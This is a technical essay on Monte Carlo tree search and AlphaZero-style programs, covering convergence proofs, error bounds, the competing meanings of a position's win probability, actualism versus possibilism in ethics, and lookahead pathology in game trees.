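In the game of three moves, the estimates after the opening moves are 0.80 for A, which takes the queen, and 0.55 for the quiet move B. The true values are 0 for A and 1 for B. If the search goes one move deeper, the opponent picks the reply with the lower estimate in each case, which gives 0.75 for A and 0.45 for B. The error for A falls from 0.80 to 0.75, but the error for B rises from 0.45 to 0.55. Searching one more move reaches the end of the game, and both errors disappear.

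In a game without draws, every true value is 0 or 1. An evaluator whose errors stay below one half therefore rates every won position above 0.5 and every lost position below it, so it can play perfectly by looking one move ahead. An evaluator that needs more search must sometimes be wrong by at least one half. The worst-case bound of 2e is then at least 1, which allows any mistake, so the bound gives no assurance until the search reaches the end of the game.

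Discounting changes this. Many decision problems count a reward *t* steps away at only gᵗ times its size, where the discount factor *g* is below 1. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus *g* times the value of the next situation. Each step of lookahead multiplies the evaluator's error by *g*, so after *h* steps the error is at most

gʰe.

An agent that looks *h* steps ahead before every action can therefore misjudge each action by up to gʰe, and by the argument above its choice costs at most 2gʰe. At the next step it faces the same kind of choice again. Let L be the most it can lose in total, compared with acting perfectly, from any starting point. Then L ≤ 2gʰe + gL, since the later losses also count at the discounted rate, and so

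L ≤ 2gʰe / (1 − g).

The next table gives both bounds for an evaluator with e = 1, when each step earns a reward between 0 and 1.

| Discount factor *g* | Steps of lookahead *h* | Largest error in the value | Largest total loss | Most the agent could earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.61 | 121 | 100 |

Looking ahead fifty steps limits the agent's possible loss to almost nothing when the discount factor g is 0.9, but when g is 0.99 the bound on that loss is larger than everything the agent could earn, so it doesn't rule out any loss. Chess has no discounting, so g = 1.

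These bounds assume that the search examines every action at every step. MCTS only samples them. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, prove a similar result for sampled search in discounted problems with one agent. If the leaf estimates are within ε₀ of the truth, *n* simulations give a value within

δε₀ + O(n^(−1/2)),

where δ is below 1 and depends on the depth of the tree. The first term corresponds to gʰe. The second comes from sampling and roughly halves when the number of simulations quadruples. Even infinitely many simulations in a tree of fixed depth remove only the second term, so for the evaluator's errors to wash out the tree has to keep getting deeper.

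### Convergence proofs for Monte Carlo tree search

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári gave the first convergence argument for MCTS in 2006, for a version they called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). UCT treats every position as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. It picks the move with the highest total of

average result + √(2 log t / s),

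where *t* counts visits to the position and *s* counts visits to the move.

If the search stops trying a move, *s* stays fixed while log *t* keeps growing, so the bonus eventually becomes large enough for the search to try the move again. But log *t* grows so slowly that inferior moves receive a shrinking share of the visits, and the average result at the position approaches the value of its best move. The position above it then averages over results that are approaching their true values. The same reasoning applies at each level, so the estimates at the root also approach their true values.

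The published proof has a gap. Each machine's payouts in a simple bandit are independent of one another, but the payout of a move in a tree depends on choices the search makes further down, which depend on everything it has seen so far. Shah and colleagues trace the error to a lemma that requires a kind of independence these payouts lack. The proof requires the chance of a large deviation from the expected total to fall exponentially, but earlier work had shown that for this type of rule it falls only polynomially, even in simple bandits. If the bonus is too small, bad luck may then mislead the search for too long.

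Shah and colleagues fix the argument by replacing the bonus with one that grows as t^(1/4) / s^(1/2), with constants that they adjust at each level of the tree. With this bonus, MCTS converges. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes the result as covering problems in which each action has only one possible outcome, and cites later work that extends it to random outcomes. For two-player games, Shah and colleagues mention proofs about a simpler search that starts with the whole game tree instead of building it as it goes.

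AlphaGo Zero's bonus favours moves with a high policy probability P. With its dependence on *t* included, it is proportional to

P√t / (1 + s).

Without P and the constants, the bonus for a move tried once in 10,000 visits to a position is about 3 under UCT, 10 under the repaired rule and 50 under AlphaGo Zero's rule. Shah and colleagues call AlphaGo Zero's form qualitatively similar to their own, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

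AlphaGo Zero's rule also converges for games without dice, such as chess and Go. Average results always lie between −1 and 1, while the bonus of a neglected move grows without limit, so the search keeps returning to every move with P above zero. Finished games always return their exact result. At a position where the averages for all the moves are approaching their true values, the search picks a move that is worse than the best by Δ only when the move's bonus makes up the difference. That stops happening once *s* exceeds a number proportional to P√t / Δ, so the move's share of the visits shrinks roughly as 1/√t. The average at the position therefore approaches the value of the best move, and the same argument then applies one level up. The network's estimate of each position counts only once in that position's average, so its weight falls to zero.

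The same reasoning applies to UCT when the results at the leaves are certain. The gap in the 2006 proof concerns random rewards, so it doesn't affect Gwern's claim about chess and Go. With unlimited time and memory, and a policy that gives every legal move some probability, the values in AlphaZero's tree become the true values.

### How long convergence can take

None of these arguments puts a useful limit on the time required. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, construct a tree on which UCT does extremely badly. The tree is a series of D choices between stopping and going on. With D = 20, stopping at the first choice pays 0.95, at the second 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last, where going on pays 1. The best plan is to go on every time, but going on looks worse than stopping because stopping pays less at each later choice.

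The search has to visit the early choices many times before it tries the last one often enough to find the 1. Let n_d be the number of visits, up to that moment, to the choice that comes after going on *d* times. Before the search has found the 1, going on looks worse than stopping by at least 1/D. UCT goes on only when the bonus covers this difference, which requires

n_(d−1) ≥ exp(n_d / 2D²).

With D = 20 the divisor is 800, so the inequality is weak near the end of the tree, where visits are few. But the number of visits there at least doubles with each step back towards the root, because stopping looks better and the search has tried it at least as often as going on. After enough doublings, the inequality gives the stronger bound. A choice with 28,000 visits implies about 10¹⁵ visits to the choice before it, and the number for the one before that, which is still short of the root, has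 more than 800 billion digits.

Coquelin and Munos describe the growth as D − 1 nested exponentials, which ignores the divisor but gives the right impression. They also calculated, wrongly, that with a larger bonus, of the t^(1/4) / s^(1/2) form that Shah and colleagues later used, the search would still need at least 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ rounds when D = 20. In their derivation, they added the powers of D as 1 + 2 + 3 + … instead of 1 + 2 + 4 + …. With this corrected, their inequality and the doubling together show only that the search needs at least about 1.7 million rounds at that depth. The growth is still doubly exponential for much deeper trees.

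They also propose a safer rule with a much larger bonus near the root. This rule avoids that failure but wastes effort on easy problems. If one branch contained only zeros and the other only ones, the search would still divide its visits almost equally between them for a time exponential in the tree's depth.

Ordinary games seem to be easier for UCT than this tree. *Gaussian Process Bandits for Tree Search* (2010) cites a report that UCT performed very well on Go, so the bad tree is no reason to expect AlphaZero to play badly. But the tree does show that we can't tell from a proof of convergence alone how good the values are after any particular amount of search.

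### What a "reasonable" algorithm needs

The 2019 reply made its claim only for a "reasonable" algorithm and didn't define "reasonable". The proofs depend on several conditions, each of which rules out a kind of search that could run forever and still give wrong values.

The program needs a correct model of what each move leads to. AlphaZero has one because its programmers gave it the rules. A program whose rules let a rook jump over other pieces would converge on the values of a different game. The program must also score final positions correctly. If it scored stalemate as a win, more search would make it better at steering towards stalemate. More search would not reveal either mistake, since it checks estimates only against the program's own model and scores.

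The search must also keep exploring every move. Suppose that in the game of three moves the policy gave B a probability of exactly zero, and the search skipped moves without a bonus. The search would establish that A loses but never try B, which wins. Networks like AlphaZero's normally give every move a nonzero probability, but a tiny one can delay the first visit for a very long time.

Trying every move forever isn't enough either, because the visits also have to concentrate on the best move. If a program samples all moves with equal probability and averages the results, its value for A in the game of three moves converges on 0.25, since the opponent picks a1 half the time and the player then picks the winning move half the time. Its value for B converges on 0.5. These are the correct values for random play by both sides, and further sampling will not change them to the minimax values of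 0 for A and 1 for B.

### Overrated and underrated positions

Search has a less obvious effect on an evaluator's mistakes, because it chooses which positions to look at. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, AlexMennen (2018) distinguishes two ways a Go program can fail. A program that is trying to win but plays weakly is aligned but lacks capability. One that combines a strong tree search with arbitrary ratings of positions is capable but misaligned, since it is very good at reaching positions that have nothing to do with winning.

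AlphaGo Zero could be a little like the second program. If its value function overrates some bad positions, the search favors moves that lead to them, because it chooses the move with the highest score. Suppose ten moves are equally good, and the value function independently overrates or underrates each by 0.1 with equal probability. The chance that it overrates at least one of them is 1,023 in 1,024, so the move with the highest score almost always looks 0.1 better than it is. The more moves there are to choose from, the more likely such an error is to decide the choice.

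When the search heads for an overrated position, it also examines the positions that follow. If those have lower values, they bring down the average and reduce the overestimate. AlexMennen concludes that search makes the program both more capable and better aligned. Training the network to imitate the search loses some capability and alignment because the imitation is imperfect, but the program improves over time because the search gains more than the imitation loses.

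In the game of three moves, search corrects the high estimate for A. MCTS starts with A because of that estimate, so most of its early visits go to positions after the capture. When it has tried both of the player's last moves after a2, it finds that both lose. As the average for a2 falls from 0.75 towards 0, the search chooses a2 more often for the opponent, and the value of A falls too. This makes the search more likely to visit B.

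Search corrects underestimates more slowly than overestimates, because a good move with a low estimate gets few visits. Coquelin and Munos's tree is an extreme case. Stopping at the first choice really is worth 0.95, so the search's only mistake there is to underrate continuing. AlexMennen mentions that the search will avoid good positions with mistakenly low values, but his argument that it corrects errors as it goes is much stronger for positions with high estimates.

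The correction also depends on the later estimates being better than the first. If the evaluator overrates a position and every position that follows it for the next thirty moves, a search twenty moves deep will not reveal the error. Only the final results are certain to reveal it.

AlexMennen applies the same idea to IDA. Distillation will probably always damage alignment a little, so he suggests trying to keep the damage within what the next round of amplification can repair. Finished games make such repair plausible in Go, but IDA has no equivalent, so the repair would have to come from the human overseer and the extra computing power.

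### The limit and the budget

Gwern and Turner essentially agree about what unlimited search would do. In a related discussion, Turner accepted that a system doing full backward induction, or MCTS with the reward at its leaves, optimises the reward. The theorems above are about such a system. He objected that the actual AlphaZero mostly has learned estimates at its leaves. An empty Go board allows 361 first moves and 360 replies to each, or about 130,000 two-move sequences, far more than AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations per move. So early in a game the search depends almost entirely on the network, but near the end many simulations can reach a final result.

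Gwern's comparison to a cache describes the program well in the limit, when the search has replaced every stored estimate with a computed value. It is less accurate with a realistic amount of search, because an ordinary cache returns exactly what the full computation would have returned, while the network estimates positions it has never seen and is sometimes wrong. The comparison also fits the policy better than the value function, because the policy learns from the search and the value function learns from finished games.

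Turner is right that AlphaZero is very strong without search, but this shows only that the network has learned a great deal, including from earlier searches, and not what it would do where its estimates differ from the true values. Another comment under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* supports Gwern by pointing out that a Go or chess program with a large enough search budget can beat a copy of itself as often as anyone likes. Because the two networks are identical, the extra strength can only come from the search.

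More training is a different route to the true values, and it has its own limit. A critic of Turner's post conceded that nobody can prove that deep learning converges on the policy with the highest reward, but thought it unwise to rely on the failures being harmless. Shah and colleagues do prove such a result for a much simpler learner, which estimates a new situation from the most similar ones it has already seen. Alternating between search and this kind of learning gets within ε of the optimal values everywhere, using a number of samples that grows roughly as

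ε^(−(d+4)),

where *d* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as many samples. Shah and colleagues show that this is close to the best any method can guarantee without further assumptions, since the exponent cannot be better than −(d+2). A Go board has 361 points, so a guarantee of this kind is useless there, and the success of neural networks on Go must depend on regularities in the game that the theorem does not assume.

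The LessWrong question about the dispute, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, asks for results that hold in finite time, or a reason to think the infinite limit approximates real systems well. For discounted problems, the bound gʰe holds in finite time and is useful when *g* is well below 1. For chess and Go, neither Gwern nor Turner offered a bound on how wrong the values can be after 1,600 simulations. Gwern's argument is about what the search computes as its budget grows, while Turner was describing where the program gets its values on the budget it has.

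## Which win probability counts as the true one

With unlimited time, a search like AlphaZero's converges to the result each move leads to when both sides play perfectly. In the 2019 reply, the end point of reflection is instead P(I win the game | I make this move). The two agree only if "I" and the opponent both play perfectly from then on. The chance of winning depends on who makes the remaining moves and how well they play, which the expression doesn't specify.

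### Three readings

Let V(a; σ, τ) be the player's chance of winning after move *a* if the player continues with strategy σ and the opponent with strategy τ. A strategy gives the probability of each possible move in every position. Write σ₀ and τ₀ for the way the actual player and the actual opponent will play. "The true probability of winning" could then mean at least three things:

- the result under perfect play by both sides, which is the maximum over σ of the minimum over τ of V(a; σ, τ);
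- the chance an ideal player would have against the actual opponent, which is the maximum over σ of V(a; σ, τ₀);
- the chance the actual player has against the actual opponent, V(a; σ₀, τ₀).

In the game of three moves, the player can open with A or B. A takes the queen but loses to the reply a2, while B is a quiet move after which the player can win against any reply. Suppose the opponent finds a2 30% of the time. Suppose also that the player finds the winning last move 95% of the time after a1, where it is easy to see, but 60% of the time after b1 or b2.

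| Opening move | Perfect play by both sides | Ideal player, actual opponent | Actual player, actual opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (takes the queen) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 |
| B (quiet) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The actual player does better by taking the queen, a move an ideal player would reject. An ideal player's chance against the actual opponent is never lower than the actual player's chance or the perfect-play value. But the actual player's chance can be higher than the perfect-play value, as it is for A, or lower, as for B. In the fourth combination, the actual player against a perfect opponent, A wins with probability 0 and B with probability 0.60.

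The value function estimates 0.80 for move A and 0.55 for move B. Perfect play would reverse this ranking, but the ranking is correct for this player against this opponent.

This does not mean that the player would do better without thinking. Someone who had worked out the whole game before opening could safely play B, because they would know the winning last moves. The 0.60 figure applies when the analysis that recommended B is no longer available at the last move. Chess players often end up in this situation. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) mention in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* that people regularly take a move from an engine and then find they cannot follow it up.

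### Ties under perfect play

Under perfect play, every chess move leads to a win, a draw or a loss. A position often has thirty or more legal moves, so many of them must lead to the same result. If chess is a draw, most of the opening moves have the same perfect-play value.

Perfect-play values also don't help a player choose a move in a lost position, where every move has the same value. Suppose the game of three moves had another opening, C, that lost against every reply. Under perfect play A and C would both be worth 0, although an ideal player facing this opponent wins 70% of the time with A and never with C. In a lost position, the risk-taking that Gwern cited must therefore come from estimates that haven't yet converged, because perfect-play values are the same for a good trap and a hopeless move.

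One chess-engine developer distinguishes two kinds of optimal player. The first never worsens the theoretical result and chooses arbitrarily among the moves that preserve it, so Stockfish could easily hold it to a draw. The second maximises its expected score against its particular opponent, and would make a losing move if it knew the opponent would miss the refutation. The developer guessed that their results against Stockfish would put the two players thousands of Elo points apart.

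### What trained programs estimate

A trained value function, such as AlphaGo Zero's, estimates yet another win probability. AlphaGo Zero's learned from self-play, so it approximates how often the program, at 1,600 simulations per move, beats a copy of itself from a given position. Because the program kept improving during training, the probability being estimated kept changing too.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games by human experts. It predicted the winners of professional human games better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained program within 24 hours of training. A natural explanation is that the two networks had learned to predict results for different players. A position that AlphaGo Zero would nearly always win may still be hard for a professional to win.

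Engine developers have to choose a population of players when they convert scores into percentages. A Stockfish score of +1 used to mean an advantage worth one pawn. According to Stockfish's documentation, +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning, while 0.0 means an almost certain draw, with equal chances of winning and losing. The developers fitted this conversion to games Stockfish played against itself, with 60 seconds for each side and 0.6 seconds added per move. They caution that the chances depend on the opponent and the time control, and that a player with a negative score may still beat a weak opponent.

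Stockfish's developers refit the curve as the program changes. The latest refit, on 1 September 2026, used about 109 million positions from two million games. According to the developers' note, reproduced on Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a position that previously showed +0.78 now shows about +1.00. The change affects only the displayed scores and percentages, so Stockfish still chooses the same moves.

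For positions with a reference amount of material on the board, the constants in that note correspond to

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/0.199)),

where *x* is the displayed score. The chess site Lichess uses a much flatter curve, based on games between people rated around 2300. A forum user quoted it in *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, and it simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^(−0.368x)). It has no separate term for draws, so the fairest comparison is with Stockfish's expected score, which counts a draw as half a win.

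| Score shown | Stockfish against itself: chance of a win | Stockfish against itself: expected score | Lichess formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.7% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.5 | 7.5% | 54% | 55% |
| +1.0 | 50% | 75% | 59% |
| +2.0 | 99.3% | 99.7% | 68% |

The comparison is only rough, because the scale changes between versions of Stockfish and the forum user suspected that neither site's page had kept up. But much of the difference in the last row is clearly because Stockfish almost always wins from +2.0 against itself, while strong human players often fail to win from there.

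### Training on more careful play

AlphaZero's value function learns from the results of training games, in which the program plays worse than it does in competition. To reach a variety of positions in training, the program adds random noise to the policy at the start of each search and draws its move at random, whereas in competition it plays the most visited move.

Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, looked for better numbers to train on. They would ideally use the values of optimal play, but these are too expensive to compute, so they aimed for the results of the program playing its most visited moves. They compared the original target, the result of the finished game, with three others taken from the search tree:

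- Soft-Z is the search's average value for the current position.
- A0C is the search's average value for the position after its most visited move.
- A0GB, their own proposal, follows the most visited move at every step to the end of the tree and takes the network's estimate there.

Soft-Z and A0C still average over moves that the search tried only for exploration. A0GB leaves these moves out, but it depends on a single estimate, so it is noisier.

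The first test was a row of eight squares. Going right all the way earns 0.1, stepping up ends the game with 0, and stepping down ends it with −1, so the best policy is to go right every time. After 40,000 games with 100 simulations per move, only the program trained with A0GB preferred to go right from every square. It had visited square 7 a total of 540 times, while the program trained with the original target had visited it 14 times.

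The original target's low values may still be accurate for a player who explores. Suppose a player always tries to go right but steps down by mistake 2% of the time. The chance of making eight moves without a mistake is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so the expected reward is about 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15 × 1 = −0.06. That player should step up immediately and take 0. The values become wrong only when someone uses them to guide a player who no longer makes such mistakes.

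Willemsen and colleagues also trained programs on Connect Four and on 6 × 6 Breakthrough, a game of advancing pieces. Programs trained with any of the three alternative targets learned faster and finished stronger than those trained with the original, even though the exploration settings had been tuned for the original. There was little difference between the three alternatives. The results support moving away from the outcomes of exploratory games, but A0GB's extra advantage appeared only in the row of squares.

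### An unknown opponent

In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the "value" of a chess position is mostly not well defined. He said that Stockfish's evaluation reflects its chance of winning against itself, and he saw no clear way to convert that into a chance of beating one's actual opponent. A reader pointed out that Stockfish's current network learned from games played by Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, so its evaluation reflects Leela's self-play instead.

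Ngo wanted a theory that covers things good players do but minimax does not. For example, when an opponent makes a surprisingly bad move, a sensible player suspects a trap. Ngo suggested valuing a position on the assumption that the opponent deliberately chose to reach it. The player's suspicion should depend on the opponent's alternatives. A pointless-looking queen sacrifice is alarming from someone with many good moves, but much less so from someone who is already losing. So the estimate for each position would depend on estimates elsewhere in the game tree. Ngo saw that a computer able to do the whole calculation would not need to consider the opponent's intentions, because it could determine whether the trap worked.

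A commenter objected that minimax without limits on computation has none of these problems. Ngo agreed. He had already revised his claim that minimax is incomplete, saying instead that it leaves out much of good strategy for players with limited computation. The perfect-play value is well defined whatever the opponent knows. It is the result a perfect player can guarantee against anyone, which may be very different from the chance of beating a particular person.

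Another commenter proposed averaging over possible opponents. If *m* is the list of moves so far, the value of the position is

Σₚ E(m, p) · P(p | m),

where *p* ranges over the programs the opponent might be, P(p | m) is the probability that the opponent is *p* given the moves so far, and E(m, p) is the expected result for a player who knows they are facing *p*.

Suppose that in the game of three moves the opponent is equally likely to be an expert, who always finds a2, or the weaker opponent from before, who finds it 30% of the time. The actual player now wins with A, taking the queen, half as often as before, with probability 0.33, and still wins with B with probability 0.60. A is better only if the player is more than 90% sure of facing the weaker opponent, since 0.60 / 0.665 is about 0.90. To become that sure from even odds, the player would need to have seen earlier moves that the weaker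 opponent was more than nine times as likely to play as the expert.

The formula is flawed because E(m, p) assumes the player knows who the opponent is. A player with that knowledge would take the queen against the weaker opponent and play B against the expert, winning (0.665 + 0.60)/2 = 0.6325 of the time on average. Without it, the player can win at most 0.60 of the time. The fix is to choose one strategy for all possible opponents and then average its results. The answer still depends on which opponents the player considers likely before the game starts, which the rules of chess don't determine.

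### Planning for a fallible partner

Hamade and colleagues tested how much it helps to allow for mistakes on one's own side. They paired strong programs with Maia, a program trained to imitate people rated 1100 on Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile there. Before each move, a coin toss decided whether the strong program or Maia played it, and the two could not communicate. Their opponents were a similar pair with Leela as the strong program.

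One of their strong programs considers every way the coin could fall over the next two moves, one by each side, and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning. Its team scored 66.5% against Leela's team, counting draws as half. Playing alone against Leela in ordinary chess, it scored only 14%.

Another program, Maia with tree search added, scored 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess but won the team matches. It scored about 60% in "hand and brain", a variant in which the strong player names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move. Ordinary Maia did badly in the strong program's place, so weakness alone does not explain these results. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that he does the same as these programs when he has a weaker partner, often picking moves that suit the partner but are not the best.

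In the coin-toss games, by a strong engine's evaluation, the moves of the program that planned for the coin lowered its team's win probability by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But Maia's moves lowered it by 3.37 points on that program's team and 4.21 on Leela's. Some of this gap may come from giving the opposing Maia difficult positions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of protecting one's own partner. It does show that the program with the stronger individual moves can lose when a weaker player has to continue from the positions it creates.

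### Actualism and possibilism

Moral philosophers disagree about a similar choice. Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom Holly Smith introduced in 1978. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate job. If she agrees and never writes the comments, the student gets no job. The professor could write the comments, but if she agreed to, she would freely choose not to.

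Possibilists hold that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her, while actualists hold that she should decline, because of what would actually happen if she agreed. Jackson and Pargetter (1986) defended the actualist answer in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. Possibilism resembles judging a move by an ideal player's chance of winning against the actual opponent, since it assumes the best later choices from the agent but not from anyone else. Actualism resembles judging the move by the actual player's chance of winning.

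The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster. It implies that the professor should agree to write the comments even though she won't write them, and even if the student would then get no job and take their own life. Possibilists answer that she has an unconditional duty to agree and write them, and a conditional duty to decline given that she won't. Actualists also point out that a friend who knew her would tell her to decline. Fred Feldman replied that giving advice is an act, and the best advice to give may be false. For example, if hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, but he always does the opposite of what he is told, nobody should tell him to turn right.

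Christopher Woodard moved the problem from morality to self-interest. In his example, Smith would benefit from a flight but is afraid of flying, and if he bought a ticket he would not board the plane. Woodard found it hard to believe that Smith's not boarding has no bearing on whether he should buy the ticket. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, replied that boarding is under Smith's control in either kind of case, so he should buy the ticket and board.

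Actualism has its own disturbing consequences. It seems to imply that the professor need not help, just because she is unreliable. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. According to actualism, he ought to kill the one. Jackson and Pargetter soften these consequences by making each duty relative to a set of options. Between agreeing and declining, the professor ought to decline, but among the longer courses of action she ought to agree and write the comments. They therefore give up the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. The professor can still avoid doing wrong, because if she agreed and wrote the comments, it would not be true that agreeing leads to no comments, so she would have had no duty to decline.

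Views known as securitism fall in between. They count a later failure against a choice only if the agent lacks a certain kind of control over it now. On one account, she has that control if wanting now to do the later act would be enough to make it happen. The professor should therefore agree if firmly resolving today to write the comments would ensure that she writes them, and decline if no resolution she made today would have any effect.

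By that test, the player in the game of three moves should allow for their later mistakes. Wanting to find the winning last move after B doesn't help them see it, and they will miss it 40% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ignorance or lack of skill can cause a later failure, but the debate has focused on failures of character, where the complaint about letting people off too easily is strongest. That complaint has little force against someone who is trying to win. A possibilist who counts every move the player could physically make must still recommend B. Zimmerman's later version counts the expected value of acts the agent can perform intentionally, and a player who doesn't know which move wins arguably cannot play that move intentionally.

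A person can allow for their failings and still work to correct them. In another example from this debate, Andy will give to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who writes about helping the poor. He could play video games tonight and still give tomorrow, but he wouldn't. Possibilism permits the video games, while actualism requires the reading because it changes what he will do. The chess player can likewise study endings. Once they find the winning move after B more than 66.5% of the time, B is the better opening for them too.

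## What limited search yields

In the game of three moves, a deeper search can strengthen a wrong preference. Move A takes the queen but loses, while the quiet move B wins. When the search includes the opponent's reply, the estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.75 for A and from 0.55 to 0.45 for B, so A's lead grows from 0.25 to 0.30. A player who saw A ranked first in both searches, with a wider lead in the deeper one, could easily take that as a reason to stop searching.

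The game is extreme in that whenever the side to move has a won position, exactly one of its two moves keeps the win. How often real searches go wrong in this way depends on how common such positions are and on how the evaluator's errors in neighbouring positions are related.

### Playing strength and search budget

More search usually makes a program much stronger. AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 rating points from five seconds of search per move. If the rating formula holds for a gap that large, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

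Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated how much search improves KataGo. Without search, the version they tested was about as good as a weak professional, with a rating of roughly 2,738, compared with 3,845 for the best human. Compared with no search, eight simulations per move added about 325 points and 512 added about 1,762, which put KataGo more than 600 points above the best human. They extrapolated that going from 1,600 to 80,000 simulations would add about 834 points to an older KataGo network's rating, or nearly 150 for each doubling. These estimates assume that a program's results against some opponents predict its results against others.

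Training can replace some of this search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9 × 9 board, a network trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. At that rate, a network that needs to search 150 positions per move would need to search only 10 after ten times the training. Jones had expected search to require much less computation than training for the same improvement, and suggested as a reason that a search only has to solve the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

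Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's training computation wins about two games in three, until play becomes nearly perfect. The odds would be the same if the program drew twice as many random numbers as its opponent and the highest number won. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength grows with training in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago.

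A large network can play chess very well with no search of its own. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter network on Stockfish's evaluations of positions from ten million games. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess. Stockfish produced those evaluations by searching, so the network learned its quick estimates from the results of extensive lookahead.

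### Lookahead pathology

In some artificial games, searching deeper makes decisions worse, an effect called lookahead pathology. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) described an infinite class of game trees on which deeper search makes decisions increasingly random, and Nau (1983) reported that this happens with a wide class of evaluation functions. Don Beal also found in 1980 that minimax can amplify an evaluation function's errors. Much of this work used Judea Pearl's P-game, a model that makes each final position a win or a loss at random, independently of its neighbours.

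A simple model shows how the errors grow. Every position offers two moves, and a position is won for the side to move if at least one move leaves the other side in a lost position. The positions where the search stops are won or lost at random, independently of each other. The proportion of wins stays the same from one level of the tree to the next only if 62% of positions are won for the side to move. The evaluator is wrong about the winner 1% of the time, also at random.

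The search then backs up these judgements by one move. In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. Misjudging either one makes the loss look like a win, so the error rate for lost positions rises to about 2%. In a won position with two winning moves, the evaluator would have to misjudge both, which happens only once in 10,000 cases. But 76% of the won positions in this model have a single winning move, and misjudging that move is enough to make the win look like a loss. Overall, the error rate rises from 1% to 1.5% after backing up two moves and to about 7.5% after ten, so the player would judge the current position better by applying the evaluator to it directly.

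Let *q* be the share of won positions that have only one winning move. Backing up values by two moves then multiplies a small error rate by about 2*q*, because the error rate doubles at lost positions and is multiplied by *q* at won ones. Search therefore makes the judgement worse if *q* is above one half and better if it is below. With *q* = 0.2, backing up by ten moves would reduce the error rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

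Real games mostly escape pathology, and the most common explanation, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), is that neighbouring positions resemble each other. A chess player who is a queen ahead will still be winning after most sensible moves, so *q* is low there. The paper cites work by Mitja Luštrek and colleagues suggesting that a more realistic model of the evaluator's errors might be enough to remove the pathology. Evaluators also tend to become more accurate near the end of a game, whereas the simple model keeps their accuracy constant.

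In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) tried to reconcile the explanations. They found that pathology is worst when positions offer many moves, neighbouring positions have little in common and the evaluator gives only a few distinct values. Pathology was not widespread in real games, but they found it in parts of chess and in some variants of Kalah, a game of sowing seeds into pits.

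Chess is so favourable to search that searching deeper can improve play even with a useless evaluator. The Chessprogramming wiki cites a 1994 experiment by Beal and Martin Smith in which deeper search improved play when the leaf values were random numbers. A likely reason is that the highest of many random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of a few. For random numbers between 0 and 1, the highest of thirty averages 0.97 and the highest of five averages 0.83. The search therefore favours positions where the player has many moves and the opponent has few, which is usually an advantage in chess.

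Pathology can still occur locally in a game where search helps overall. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau argue in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* that every game both players can win should have some sections where deeper search is worse. They modified minimax to try to recognise these sections and stop early there. By their argument, chess and Go should also have positions like the opening of the game of three moves, but this doesn't tell us how often a player will meet one.

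### Traps and averages in Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS has trouble with moves that look good but lose quickly. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied shallow traps, which are moves that let the opponent force a win within a few turns. Such traps are unlikely in Go but surprisingly common in chess, even in grandmaster games. Unlike minimax, the UCT version of MCTS failed to identify them in chess and spent a lot of time exploring much deeper lines than necessary.

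Taking the queen in the game of three moves is a shallow trap. Suppose the opponent had thirty replies instead of two, and only one of them won. If the search tried each reply once, scoring the winning reply 0 and the others 0.80, the average for the capture would be 0.77, hardly lower than before. Minimax would score the capture 0 immediately, whereas the average would approach 0 only as the search concentrated its visits on the winning reply.

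The same three researchers wrote in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) that attempts to repeat UCT's success in chess had failed. AlphaZero later used MCTS to beat Stockfish, so the method can work in chess despite the traps. AlphaZero's policy probably helps, because the search examines the opponent's best reply early if the policy gives that reply a high probability.

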